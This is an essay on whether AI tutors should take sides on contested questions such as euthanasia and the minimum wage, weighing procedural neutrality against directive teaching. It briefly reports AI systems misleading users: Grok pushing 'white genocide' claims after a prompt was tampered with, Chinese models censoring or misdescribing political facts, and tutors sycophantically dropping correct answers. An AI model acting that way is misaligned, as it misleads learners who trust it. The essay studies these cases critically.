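# AI tutors on contested questions: one-sided teaching, balance and the learner's own judgement

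## AI tutors, contested questions and epistemic autonomy

An AI tutor is a language model set up to teach a learner in conversation, using explanations, hints and questions of its own. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) describes tutors ranging from commercial homework assistants to research prototypes in university courses, and cites randomised trials in which AI tutoring matched or beat active-learning classes on short-term gains. Schools have adopted the technology quickly. Miami-Dade County in Florida rolled out Google's Gemini chatbot for more than 100,000 high school students (Singer, 2026, *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns*), and El Salvador is working with xAI to build a tutor for over a million students. In Estonia, university researchers worked with OpenAI to make its service for schools respond to pupils' queries with questions.

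Most tutoring concerns algebra, grammar or chemistry, where the answer is known. Questions on which informed people disagree are harder to teach. A tutor can lead the learner towards one answer to such a question, openly or not, and people differ on whether it ever should.

### How a tutor comes to favour a side

Most AI tutors are general-purpose models given extra instructions. The model's maker trains it. The developer, often a different company or a school, builds the tutor on that model and writes its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the learner writes anything. A system prompt can set the subject, the tone, the assumed age of the learner and whether the tutor gives answers outright. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a tutor of this kind, which combines the company's ordinary ChatGPT models with "custom system instructions" written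 with teachers and other specialists. OpenAI chose instructions because it could revise them quickly, accepting that some behaviour would be inconsistent, and planned to train the same behaviour into its main models later.

The learner often cannot read the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions to the AI tutor. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, tells them to assume that users may not see these instructions. The models should generally follow even odd instructions if a legitimate business reason is plausible, as a new employee would. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells its chatbot not to discuss the weather.

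The plainest way to make a tutor one-sided is to instruct it to bring learners to one answer on a contested question. Researchers call the result prompted bias. Someone can add such an instruction without permission. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a podcast's account had asked about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to the company, whoever made the change had bypassed its review process.

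A developer can also train a model to favour one side, and the bias then does not appear in the system prompt. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and companies to screen and retrain models to prevent illegal content. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five between 0% and 2.8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The gap was smaller on less sensitive topics, which is consistent with companies complying with the rules, though Pan and Xu caution that this kind of comparison cannot prove it.

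Finally, a model can be biased without anyone intending it. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) measured how this latent bias affects readers. They gave 1,912 American participants short accounts of two historical events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summary. Others read one by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, written with no political instruction or with a liberal or conservative slant. All the summaries were factually accurate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers' average opinion on related issues afterwards was 3.47 for Wikipedia, 3.57 for the uninstructed model, 3.67 for the liberal version and 3.36 for the conservative one. The latent effect is small and comes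 from a single reading with no conversation, but it is about half the size of the effect of the deliberate liberal slant. The conservative slant moved mainly readers who were already conservative, and one explanation Shu and colleagues offer is that the instruction conflicted with the model's own bias. If so, any slant in a developer's system prompt is added to a bias the model already has.

Latent bias can also appear in non-political subjects. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, discuss a Khan Academy chatbot that, speaking as Jay Gatsby, explained the green light in *The Great Gatsby* as Gatsby's yearning for the past and hope of reunion with Daisy. That reading is respectable, but the chatbot presented it as the meaning of a symbol that teachers usually leave open. Human teachers do this too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the machine case differs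 because one system answers very many people, because people tend to take its polished reply as final, and because there is no identifiable author to argue with. The bias can also come from the learner. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) documents tutors that abandon a correct lesson when a student defends a beginner's mistake in impressive jargon.

### Contested questions

A contested question is one on which informed and reasonable people still disagree. They may disagree because the evidence is incomplete, because they hold different values, or both. A question does not become contested because many people reject evidence they have not seen or will not look at. Philosophers of education dispute the exact test for whether a question is contested.

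The shape of the Earth is settled, and a tutor that staged a debate about it would mislead the learner about the state of knowledge. Evolution is settled among biologists, but some families and religious communities reject it, and American public schools have faced charges of indoctrination for teaching it. Informed people can therefore agree on a question that is still disputed in the classroom. Whether to raise the minimum wage is contested, partly because economists' estimates of the job losses vary and partly because people weigh a lost job against a higher wage differently. Whether euthanasia should be legal is also contested, but that disagreement depends less on facts. Two people can agree on everything known about safeguards and patients and still disagree about the value of life and the right to end it.

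### Two readings of epistemic autonomy

Critics usually object that a one-sided tutor damages the learner's epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own beliefs. Philosophers have used the term in two different senses, and the objection is sound in only one of them.

If epistemic autonomy means self-reliance, autonomous thinkers work everything out alone. Matheson and Lougheed's *Introduction* to a book on the puzzles of epistemic autonomy quotes Elizabeth Fricker's description of a person who "takes no one else's word for anything". Neither Fricker nor most other writers on the subject recommend this. The chapter also quotes John Hardwig, who expected that pursuing such autonomy in every area would leave him with "uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, similarly points out that most of what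 anyone knows about distant places, past events, medicine or the climate came from other people.

This reading would rule out most teaching. A determined pupil could establish the shape of the Earth with sticks and shadows, but no pupil can personally dig up the fossils, sequence the genomes and date the rocks that support evolution. A biology teacher who wanted self-reliant pupils would have to stop after a few experiments. Balance would not help either, because a learner must still take an even-handed tutor's word for what studies of the minimum wage found. If relying on others is the problem, a neutral tutor is as objectionable as a one-sided one.

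The competence reading requires people to weigh reasons well and choose sensibly whom to trust, which a school can teach them to do. Robert Roberts and Jay Wood describe the autonomous person as "properly regulated by others". For Thomas Scanlon, such a person may rely on someone's judgement but must have independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct, and must weigh it against contrary evidence. Levy would drop the word autonomy and speak of intellectual interdependence, because he thinks the old label encourages people who "do their own research" into conspiracy theories. He objects largely to the name, since the skill he describes, thinking with others without becoming servile to them, is close to what Scanlon asked for.

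On the competence reading of epistemic autonomy, Scanlon's learner needs grounds for trusting the source. *How should AI knowledge be governed?*, a 2026 paper on AI in educational assessment, argues that students already treat AI systems as a de facto authority on whether they have understood something, though these systems lack the accountability that human experts have. A learner who cannot see the system prompt also doesn't know when somebody has told the tutor which answer to reach. A tutor that argued just as hard for one side but disclosed its instructions would do less damage to this part of the learner's autonomy.

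How much independence to ask of a learner may also depend on the question. Matheson and Lougheed note that few people object to deferring to an archaeologist about the age of a pot, but many object to adopting a moral belief just because someone else holds it. By this distinction, it is easier to justify deferring to experts on evolution than on euthanasia. The minimum wage involves both kinds of question, because a learner can reasonably defer on the employment figures but still has to decide what matters more.

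### Four accounts of indoctrination

The worst thing a one-sided tutor might do is indoctrinate its students. Lang (2007) recounts in *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project* that American educators used "indoctrination" as a synonym for education until the early twentieth century, and that its negative sense developed with John Dewey's progressive movement, which objected to implanting ideas in children. From the 1960s, philosophers tried to say what was wrong with indoctrination by examining the teacher's aim, the method, the content and the result, but they all had human teachers in mind.

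Ivan Snook's definition of indoctrination is the best known of those based on the teacher's aim. He holds that a person indoctrinates by teaching with the intention that pupils believe something "regardless of the evidence". This is hard to apply to an AI tutor because it is unclear whether a language model has intentions. That hardly matters if a system prompt reads "bring the student to oppose euthanasia and never concede a point", because the developer has the aim and uses the tutor as a school board might use a textbook. But if the bias is latent, nobody has the aim, so the teaching is not indoctrination by Snook's definition, even if no pupil will reconsider the belief afterwards. Critics had already raised this problem with human teachers. In slides from 2023, Beddor at the University of Florida uses the example of Mark, a fervent Marxist teaching political philosophy, to argue that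 a teacher can indoctrinate without meaning to.

Accounts based on method avoid the problem, since a transcript shows the method whatever lies behind it. Ben Spiecker's list of the indoctrinator's moves, which Lang quotes, includes appeals to an absolute authority, "smuggling away relevant evidence" and ignoring critical questions. An inspector could ask a tutor teaching about the minimum wage for the best study on the other side and check its answer. But a tutor can engage with criticism and still indoctrinate. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, notes that students who learn a doctrine together with its supporting arguments and ready-made rebuttals can answer some of their critics and still seem indoctrinated. This objection applies more strongly to software than to people, because a language model can produce a fluent reply to nearly any objection a fifteen-year-old thinks of. A one-sided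 tutor could therefore pass a test that a clumsy human zealot would fail. R. M. Hare raises the opposite objection, that children learn multiplication tables by uncritical drill and nobody calls that indoctrination.

Other writers locate the fault in what the teacher teaches, usually an ideology or a doctrine without rational support. This account is easy to apply to an AI tutor because it doesn't depend on the teacher's intentions. It would allow lessons on the shape of the Earth but object to a tutor that taught one answer on euthanasia as fact. Hare replied that the account presupposes a right doctrine and a teacher who knows what it is. For an AI tutor, the developer or the maker would need that knowledge, depending on which of them drew up the list of permitted conclusions. Thomas Green added that one can indoctrinate people with the truth, but they will not know that it is the truth.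 An example is a pupil whom a tutor has drilled to affirm evolution but who cannot give a single reason for it. Ranalli's longer paper, *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination*, narrows the suspect content to teaching which includes the proviso that taking the alternatives seriously is itself wicked or irrational. One could search a tutor's replies for such a proviso without knowing who or what put it there.

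The remaining account judges teaching by its result and counts it as indoctrination if it leaves people dogmatic, so that they dismiss relevant challenges to what they believe. This account applies to an AI tutor without adjustment, because it concerns the learner's mind and assumes nothing about the teacher's. It therefore provides the most useful working definition for AI tutors: indoctrination is teaching that leaves a person holding a belief that reasons can no longer change. However, no transcript can establish that result, and a test at the end of the lesson hardly can, since a belief that looks rigid then may give way in a month. The definition also counts some harmless cases as indoctrination, such as Ranalli's pupils who dogmatically believe that the Earth is round and have never heard a flat-earther's argument.

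Some philosophers doubt that any definition can usefully separate indoctrination from education. Sonia Maria Pavel argues in *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that every definition covers processes no education can do without. Small children acquire a language, habits and attachments before they can assess them, and even a college student cannot independently judge whether the syllabus was right to leave out certain philosophers. Pavel thinks talk of indoctrination lets people avoid the real question of what schools should teach. The argument is persuasive about a whole upbringing, but it has less force against a comparison of two tutors teaching groups of sixteen-year-olds about the minimum wage, where one can ask which group still changes its mind when given a good reason.

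### Four views of the tutor's role

Some hold that an AI tutor should not take sides on contested questions, but should set out the positions and challenge the learner on each. Others think it should teach what the arguments support, with as much confidence as those arguments justify. A third view is that families, faiths and states may commission a tutor that teaches their outlook, as they have long chosen schools and teachers. A fourth is that the tutor should argue sides as an exercise, so that learners can practise against a strong opponent they know is playing a part.

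Each of these views about what ought to happen depends partly on facts. The first is how much a conversation with a persuasive model changes belief, and how much of that change remains some weeks later. If the lasting effect is very small, the whole dispute matters less. The second is why learners change their minds. They may do so because of reasons they could restate and test, or because the tutor was fluent, patient and always had another reply. The view that tutors should teach what the arguments support depends on the first kind of change being common. Research on conceptual change, the restructuring of ideas a learner already has, is relevant here. The case for tutors not taking sides depends on whether they can be neutral at all, which the history summaries give some reason to doubt. Both the commissioned tutor and the sparring partner are much easier to defend if learners notice the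 influence and go on judging for themselves.

There appears to be no long trial of a one-sided AI tutor with real pupils. The available evidence comes mostly from studies of adults, single sessions, topics with a known answer, and the effects of human schooling on children over many years.

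## The view that the tutor should not take sides

The fullest attempt to teach this way began in 1967, when the Schools Council and the Nuffield Foundation, two British funders of curriculum reform, asked Lawrence Stenhouse to design a humanities course for pupils aged 14 to 16. The government planned to raise the school leaving age, so schools would soon have to teach many teenagers who would otherwise have left for work. In Stenhouse's Humanities Curriculum Project, pupils discussed war, poverty, the family, and law and order. MacDonald (1975), in *Safari Profiles*, records the team's question: "how is a teacher in a democracy to handle controversial value issues?"

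Stenhouse proposed procedural neutrality, a policy under which the teacher runs the discussion without supporting any side. The teacher was neutral only on the issue under discussion and was still responsible for the quality of the argument. The project openly preferred evidence to assertion.

### What the neutral chair did

The team supplied packs of printed extracts, photographs, recordings and films. A teacher gave a poem or a piece of sociology to a group of up to about 15 pupils, sitting in a circle, and chaired the discussion. The chair listened, summarised, controlled interruptions, brought in new evidence and put up with silence. The chair did not express a view on the issue or press the group to agree. In an ordinary lesson, pupils read a text, the teacher checks that they have understood it, and then they discuss it. Stenhouse reversed the last two steps because he thought pupils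 came to understand a text by comparing their interpretations.

The project also asked teachers to tape these discussions and listen for ways they revealed their opinions, such as saying "well done" after some contributions or choosing evidence that steered the group. An AI tutor that opens its replies with praise would fail the same check. Pupils still looked for signs of the teacher's opinion. In one school, a member of Stenhouse's team asked a class why it had sat silent in front of the readings. The pupils said that they disagreed with the readings, and that the teacher must agree with them or he wouldn't have handed them out.

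In *Changing the World of the Classroom by Understanding It*, Stenhouse's colleague Rudduck (1988) gives two reasons for the chair's restraint. Pupils are used to treating teachers as authorities, so a teacher who joins in gives one view more weight than its arguments deserve. Pupils also have to take responsibility for their conclusions, which they can do only if they have weighed the evidence themselves and can explain their reasons. Stenhouse believed that people lose some of their humanity when an authority overrules their judgement. He wanted something close to the competence reading of epistemic autonomy, not self-reliance, since his pupils depended on other people's evidence and on each other.

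The evidence that it worked is mixed. MacDonald, who worked on the evaluation, reports that 36 schools tried the course from 1968 to 1970, with reactions ranging from "dismal failure to spectacular success". Tests suggested that pupils of trained teachers gained in language skills and self-esteem, though MacDonald calls the testing seriously flawed in execution. Those pupils also had new materials and an unfamiliar kind of lesson, so it is hard to attribute the gains to neutrality. A smaller trial in six schools did not confirm an earlier researcher's conclusion that teaching about race in itself increases prejudice.

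### Public institutions and reasonable disagreement

While Stenhouse's reasons concern what is good for the pupil, liberal political philosophers add one about what a school is entitled to do. Parents must have their children educated and taxpayers must pay for public schools, whatever their religion or politics. People who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree about how to live, and John Rawls argued that a state should not use its power to promote one reasonable outlook over another. A public school that taught pupils to oppose or support euthanasia would come close to doing that, using money from people who disagree.

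Governments also make this argument. In *Teaching children to participate in the contest of ideas*, Johnston (2022) quotes Nadhim Zahawi, then England's education secretary, who wanted children to "begin to form their own independent opinions" without influence from their teachers' personal views.

The liberal argument applies directly to an AI tutor that a public school district buys, but less well to one that a family chooses and pays for, since neither the family nor the company is the state. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, offer an argument that can also cover private tutors. They think neutrality is meant to keep the trust of people on both sides, and that one source everybody trusts is better than a separate source for each camp. They want enough of the widely used AI systems to be neutral, not every AI system.

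They define a neutral answer by two conditions. No other answer could raise approval on one side without lowering it on the other, and among the answers that meet this condition, the neutral one has the smallest gap in approval between the sides. To test this definition, they asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI answers on 20 issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers that argued the reader's own side scored about 0.75, and answers that argued the opposite side scored just under 0.5. A balanced answer, with a short paragraph for each side, scored 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. The participants were not pupils, and approving of one answer is very different from learning from it. Still, the result is evidence against the worry that nobody with strong opinions would accept a neutral tutor.

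### Why a model has more reason for restraint than a teacher

A teacher with strong views on the minimum wage may influence a few hundred pupils, who also have other teachers with other views, whereas one model can teach millions. Suppose that teachers' leanings vary independently around a middle position, with a standard deviation of σ. The average lean of *n* teachers then has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, which for 10,000 teachers is a hundredth of σ. If every class uses the same model, *n* is 1 however many pupils there are, and no leanings cancel out. Real teachers' leanings are not independent, because teachers often have similar training and textbooks, so the difference is smaller than the formula suggests. But even a small shift, such as the tenth of a point that Shu and colleagues found among readers of history summaries by an uninstructed model, would matter more if it moved a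 whole country's pupils in the same direction.

Competition between makers would solve this if their models leaned in different directions, but they only partly do. *MillStone* (2025) tested nine models on a set of contested issues. On 26 of the issues, about a quarter, all the models differed by less than 10% in how often they took a given side, and on 21 of those nearly all the answers supported the same side. The models disagreed on many other issues. Claude Opus 4, for instance, was the only one strongly against school uniforms. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites research in which the outputs of different model families converge on a narrow set of ideas, and warns that the variety of knowledge people can reach may shrink. According to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), what the models converge on is skewed towards the values of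 English-speaking and better-off populations.

Neutrality reduces the problem of scale but does not remove it. A neutral tutor still has to choose which positions to describe and which arguments to give for each, and it will tend to make the same choices for everyone. If it regularly leaves out the disability-rights case against euthanasia, millions of pupils may never hear that case.

Pupils defer to a teacher partly because of the teacher's role, which was Rudduck's concern. A model also has a different kind of advantage, because it can reply at once, on any subject, for as long as the pupil keeps going, and few fifteen-year-olds can tell a sound argument from a polished bad one at that speed. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) cites several studies in which politically biased models shaped users' opinions. It questions whether any model can be fully neutral, but recommends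 getting as close as possible and proposes eight methods for doing so.

Communities can also hold a teacher to account more easily than an AI company. The teachers in Stenhouse's project took a risk even though they withheld their opinions. MacDonald warns that the course could harm a teacher's career, and that some local authorities would back teachers who feared a hostile community reaction while others firmly declined. Parents can confront a head teacher or vote out a school board, but they have no comparable hold over a company abroad whose model talks to their child in private. OpenAI shows some discomfort with having this kind of influence in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which says that if the company trained its models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

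### Objections to neutrality

In *The Neutral Teacher* (1975), Mary Warnock, a philosopher and former headmistress, objected that a teacher who never reaches a conclusion fails to show pupils how to reach one. Pupils learn to weigh evidence partly by watching someone do it, and a teacher who only chairs the discussion leaves out the hardest step. *What Are Schools For?*, a chapter of a biography of Warnock, describes her similar belief that children learn morality best by seeing their teachers behave well.

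Defenders of neutrality can reply that the chair draws many conclusions in front of the class about whether a source is reliable or an inference follows. On the issue itself, pupils see several people reason to different answers. An AI tutor could show this more fully than most teachers, by setting out step by step how a palliative-care doctor and a campaigner for assisted dying reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. The moral half of Warnock's objection also seems weaker against software, because pupils can't watch a language model live by a conviction as they can a teacher.

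The objection remains stronger for the minimum wage. Combining conflicting studies into one estimate of job losses is a skill, and a tutor that only lists the studies does not teach it. A neutral tutor could give its best estimate without recommending a policy, but only if its developer treats the estimate as a matter of fact.

Critics also doubt that teachers can hide what they think. Deborah Cotton of Plymouth University observed A-level geography teachers at three schools who were trying to teach environmental controversies neutrally. According to *It's OK to be biased* in Tes, Cotton found it easy to discern their views and thought students could have too. Pupils can more easily allow for a teacher's bias when the teacher admits it. One of Stenhouse's own team later accepted that a teacher could state a view and remain procedurally neutral, provided the class could challenge it like any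 other and the teacher then chaired fairly. He still advised against doing so early on, because pupils find it hard to separate a teacher's opinion from the teacher's authority.

A second common complaint is false balance. If a tutor gives two positions a paragraph each, the learner may assume that they have equally good evidence. That would be a serious error on the shape of the Earth or climate change. Defenders of neutrality reply that it was never meant for such questions. Stray and colleagues restricted their study to policy questions that turn on values, so they would ask whether people favour carbon taxes, but not whether the climate is changing. Participants gave low ratings to 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 14% of the one-sided ones, although false balance came up more often among the complaints about balanced answers. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school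 vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

That reply works for clear cases, but the maker or the developer of an AI tutor still has to decide which questions count as contested. The two sides of a contested question also don't always have equally good arguments. Stenhouse's method handles this better than giving each side a matching paragraph, because the chair brings in evidence as the discussion needs it and does not have to make each side look equally strong.

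MacDonald sums up the academics' charge against Stenhouse as "ethical relativism". If the teacher will not say that any answer is better than the others, pupils may conclude that none is. *What Are Schools For?* reports that Warnock blamed relativism for teachers' reluctance to teach moral values, and thought schools must teach the values all human beings share. Warnock made an exception for values that are not universal, such as sexual morality, and accepted religious instruction in these where it fitted the school's ethos.

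Stenhouse was not a relativist, since training people's judgement makes sense only if some judgements are better than others. The chair in his project asked pupils to give reasons and held those reasons to a standard. A tutor can do the same by telling a pupil that an argument is bad without saying that its conclusion is wrong. Whether pupils understand this is an empirical question, and gains in language skills and self-esteem do not show that they do. The silent class shows that pupils can misunderstand what a neutral teacher is doing until somebody explains it.

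### A fifteen-year-old asks about euthanasia

Suppose a 15-year-old asks an AI tutor whether euthanasia should be legal. A neutral tutor might start by distinguishing euthanasia, in which a doctor gives the fatal drug, from assisted suicide, in which the patient takes it. It could add that the Netherlands, Belgium and Canada allow euthanasia under certain conditions but most countries do not. Supporters argue that people should be able to decide how much suffering to bear at the end of their lives. Some opponents hold that deliberate killing is always wrong, while others fear that old, ill or disabled people would feel pressure to choose death. The tutor would mention that people dispute how well legal safeguards work, then ask which argument the pupil finds hardest to answer. It should also ask what prompted the question, because the pupil may have a dying grandparent or may be at risk.

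The tutor does not have to be neutral about mistakes. If the pupil says that Dutch doctors may end the life of anyone over 70, the tutor should reply that this is false and that Dutch law requires the patient's voluntary request.

This answer has a drawback even before the pupil asks for an opinion. A neutral tutor has to present the question as open, which is already a mistake to a family that believes deliberate killing is always wrong. Similarly, Stray and colleagues found that conservatives' approval was 26% lower for a balanced answer on abortion than for one arguing their own side. The researchers attributed drops of this size to people disapproving of any mention of the other side.

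The pupil then asks what the tutor thinks. The tutor could reply, "I'm not going to take a side on this, because thoughtful people disagree about it and I talk to a lot of students. If you tell me which way you're leaning, I'll show you the best objection to it." That would be more honest than "I'm a computer, so I don't have opinions", because the same model may well pick a side when a user insists. Most of the models in *MillStone* rarely refused to pick one, although Claude Opus 4 often did.

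Some pupils would find that useful. Others would feel dismissed and get a verdict within seconds from another chatbot, perhaps one whose developer has thought less about the matter. Pupils also would not see how the tutor weighs a right to choose against the risk of pressure on vulnerable people, which Warnock wanted teachers to show. A pupil with a dying grandparent may have wanted to hear what somebody else believes. The neutral tutor can only suggest asking a parent, a teacher or a priest, whereas a teacher acting as Stenhouse's neutral chair could have stayed after the lesson to talk.

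## The view that the tutor should teach what the arguments support

Robert Dearden and Michael Hand, two British philosophers of education, would accept a tutor that declined to tell a 15-year-old what to think about euthanasia, but they would object to one that did so on every question people disagree about. In 1981 Dearden proposed that a question is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. He used "reason" to mean the public knowledge and standards of evidence of the time, so a question can stop being controversial as evidence comes in.

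Hand built a theory of teaching on this idea. He argues that teachers should try to persuade pupils of an answer when the arguments for it are decisive, which he calls directive teaching, and should explain the arguments without trying to persuade pupils of any answer when they are inconclusive. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand calls it "tantamount to deception" to present a well-justified moral standard as a matter on which reasonable people disagree.

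Directive teaching can be done without lecturing. As Tillson (2017) explains in *When to teach for belief*, Hand allows only rational means of persuasion. A teacher can present all the relevant evidence with sound arguments, rely on pupils regarding the teacher as someone who knows, or steer a discussion with well-chosen questions. An AI tutor using questions to teach evolution might ask why whales have hip bones, let the pupil try out explanations, and bring in fossils of whales with legs if the pupil got stuck.

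### Three tests for an open question

*Reading Task* (Aldridge, 2026), a university guide to one of Hand's papers, sets out three criteria for deciding which questions to teach as open. One is the behavioural criterion, which counts a question as open if people disagree about it. Hand dismisses this criterion because somebody disagrees with almost every claim, including the claim that the Earth is round.

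By the political criterion, a moral question is open if the state's public values, meaning its commitment to basic rights and liberties, neither commend nor condemn an answer. This is close to the liberal case for neutrality. Hand replies that what people eat is their own business and the state should not force a diet on them, but it still seems a good idea for schools to encourage healthy eating. A limit on what the state may force people to do is therefore not automatically a limit on what a teacher may persuade them of.

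Dearden and Hand favour the epistemic criterion, under which a question is open if more than one answer is reasonable given the evidence and arguments. The table applies all three criteria to the running examples. Philosophers devised the political criterion for moral questions, so for the two scientific questions the table instead shows whether public institutions take a position.

| Question | Behavioural: people disagree | Political: no public position | Epistemic: more than one reasonable answer |
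|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth round? | Open | Settled | Settled |
| Did life evolve? | Open | Settled wherever the official curriculum teaches it | Settled |
| Should the minimum wage rise? | Open | Open, since basic rights do not fix a wage | Open, though some claims about its effects are plainly false |
| Should euthanasia be legal? | Open | Unclear, since laws differ and so do views of which rights apply | Open, unless the arguments on one side fail |

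The behavioural criterion counts every question as open, so it cannot help a developer sort questions. The political and epistemic criteria mostly agree about the science, but official positions can change. If a state removed evolution from its curriculum, the question would reopen under the political criterion but not under the epistemic one. If a country's law counts as its public position, a tutor following the political criterion would also treat euthanasia as settled in opposite ways in the Netherlands and Poland.

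### Hand's argument for the epistemic criterion

Hand made his main argument in a 2008 paper, *What Should We Teach as Controversial?*, and still defended it in *Revisited* (2026). The summary below includes a supporting argument from his earlier work on faith schools.

1. The central aim of education is to make pupils able and inclined to think and act rationally.
2. Rational people believe what the evidence and arguments support, whether or not everybody agrees.
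3. A teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree gives pupils the impression that consensus is what justifies a belief. Teachers should therefore endorse answers that have decisive support.
4. A teacher who endorses an answer with weak or ambiguous support gives pupils the impression that beliefs do not need good evidence. The evidence will not bring the pupils round either, so the teacher has to use something else, such as emotional pressure, and that is indoctrination.
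5. Teachers should therefore promote an answer if the support for it is decisive, and only then.

Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith object to the third step. When a maths teacher sets a problem without giving the answer, pupils do not conclude that it has none. They understand that the teacher wants them to find it. Tillson accepts this objection, and it seems right about a single lesson. It is less convincing about a tutor that a pupil uses for years and that never indicates which side of a public dispute the evidence supports.

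Tillson himself objects to the fourth step, on the grounds that reasons can make a belief rational without making it irrational to disagree. A tutor could give a learner honest reasons to oppose euthanasia, and a learner who accepted them would hold a reasonable belief based on those reasons. If Tillson is right, one-sided teaching on a contested question is not always indoctrination.

Hand partly answers this in his later wording, where he says that nobody can reliably impart a contentious belief by appealing to reason alone. If the arguments leave room for both answers, a tutor that presents them all honestly will persuade some learners but not others. A tutor that brought 95 of every 100 learners to oppose euthanasia would probably be leaving out arguments or relying on something other than arguments. A developer could check for this by comparing success rates, which is easier than establishing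 what a tutor intends.

Steering pupils towards an answer raises another difficulty. Hand agrees with another philosopher, Laurance Splitter, that a class can inquire into a settled question as long as it feels open to the pupils, and he endorses creating what Splitter calls "the illusion of unsettlement". This fits poorly with his charge that treating justified standards as open is nearly deception. He could reply that the illusion ends when the pupils reach the answer. Gregory argues in *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues* that all the usual methods of directive teaching, including steering, make rational persuasion problematic. AI tutors that teach by hints steer constantly, and a pupil who discovers that a friendly question had only one acceptable answer may wonder whether the tutor's other questions did too.

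### Questions that are still live in politics

Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied political discussion in American high schools, think the epistemic criterion is sometimes the wrong one for political questions. In *The Political Classroom* (2015) they ask whether a question is politically authentic, meaning that people are fighting over it in elections, legislatures, courts or political movements. Schools prepare pupils to govern themselves alongside people who disagree with them. A teacher who treats a question as settled while voters are still deciding it takes away some of the pupils' practice at this, and can appear to be using the classroom to influence the result.

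The usual reply is that political authenticity makes a question worth discussing but does not make both answers reasonable. A party or a rich donor can make a settled question politically contested by campaigning on it. A tutor could explain each side's position and why the dispute matters, and still point out that one side has its facts wrong.

The two criteria give the same verdict on the minimum wage and euthanasia, but different verdicts on a question such as gay rights. Hand argued in *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* (2007) that the moral objections to homosexuality are rationally indefensible, so schools should actively teach that homosexual acts are morally acceptable. In a country whose parliament was still debating whether to legalise those acts, a teacher using the test of political authenticity would present the legal question as open. Gay pupils would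 then have to listen to classmates debate whether the police should arrest gay people. Hess and McAvoy see this kind of problem. According to Jordan (2021), a history teacher who summarises their chapter on choosing issues, they also ask how to teach real controversies in a classroom that is fair and welcoming to every student.

Hess and McAvoy's criticism is more serious for an AI tutor than for a teacher, because a developer whose model taught a ballot question as settled would be teaching it that way to a large part of the next generation of voters.

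### Whether moral questions can be settled

Hand sorts moral standards into three groups: justified ones, such as keeping promises and not cheating; controversial ones, such as not eating meat; and unjustified ones, such as the prohibition of masturbation. His case for the justified standards starts from what he calls the problem of sociality. People are roughly equal in their power to help or harm each other, their sympathy for others is limited, and resources are limited too. Cooperation therefore tends to break down unless people hold themselves and each other to rules against killing, stealing and lying.

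Clayton and Stevens, in *The Poverty of Contractarian Moral Education*, doubt that Hand's argument meets his own standard. The argument is contractarian: it justifies morality by the benefits people get from mutual restraint. They list eleven prominent philosophers who reject contractarianism, including John Rawls, Derek Parfit and Thomas Scanlon. If disagreement among people who reason well makes a question open, Hand's justification is open too, and teaching it as established would be indoctrination by his definition. They recognise, however, that Hand's real test is whether the arguments leave room for another conclusion, so disagreement is only a warning that they might.

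Hand (2019), in *Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards*, accepts that reading. He replies that disagreement about morality does not extend to the most basic level, and that he needs the contractarian argument only for some basic standards, which other arguments may also support.

Philosophers who disagree about why lying is wrong still mostly agree that it is wrong. Their agreement gives good support to a tutor that tells pupils not to cheat, but much less to one that teaches as settled one theory of why cheating is wrong. Hand, however, wants pupils to accept the justification as well as the standard.

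Euthanasia shows how difficult the sorting can be. Hand's list of justified standards includes a prohibition on killing, and an opponent of euthanasia might think this settles the question. But the problem of sociality mainly explains why people need protection from being killed against their will, and it has little bearing on a patient who asks to die. The question therefore still looks open by the epistemic criterion, though a hurried teacher could easily conclude otherwise. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020) criticises Hand on this point, warning that teachers will sometimes mistake a controversial standard for an uncontroversial one and unintentionally indoctrinate pupils. In *Directing moral inquiry* (2020), Hand denies that the task is unreasonably demanding.

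### The cost of withholding a well-supported answer

Tillson rejects both of Hand's main arguments but keeps the epistemic criterion for what he calls momentous propositions, where being wrong or ignorant does serious damage. He imagines a world in which only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A heavy smoker learns that he has lung cancer and asks his doctor why nobody told him about the risk. The doctor replies, "you never asked". The doctor has not lied but has still wronged the patient. On this view, a tutor that knows the answer to an important question can wrong the learner by staying neutral.

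*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* extends a similar argument to AI tutors. Learners trust a tutor and seldom check what it tells them, so a tutor that backs away from a correction can strengthen a false belief. The paper covers only mistakes in subjects such as physics and economics, where the tutor has a standard answer to defend.

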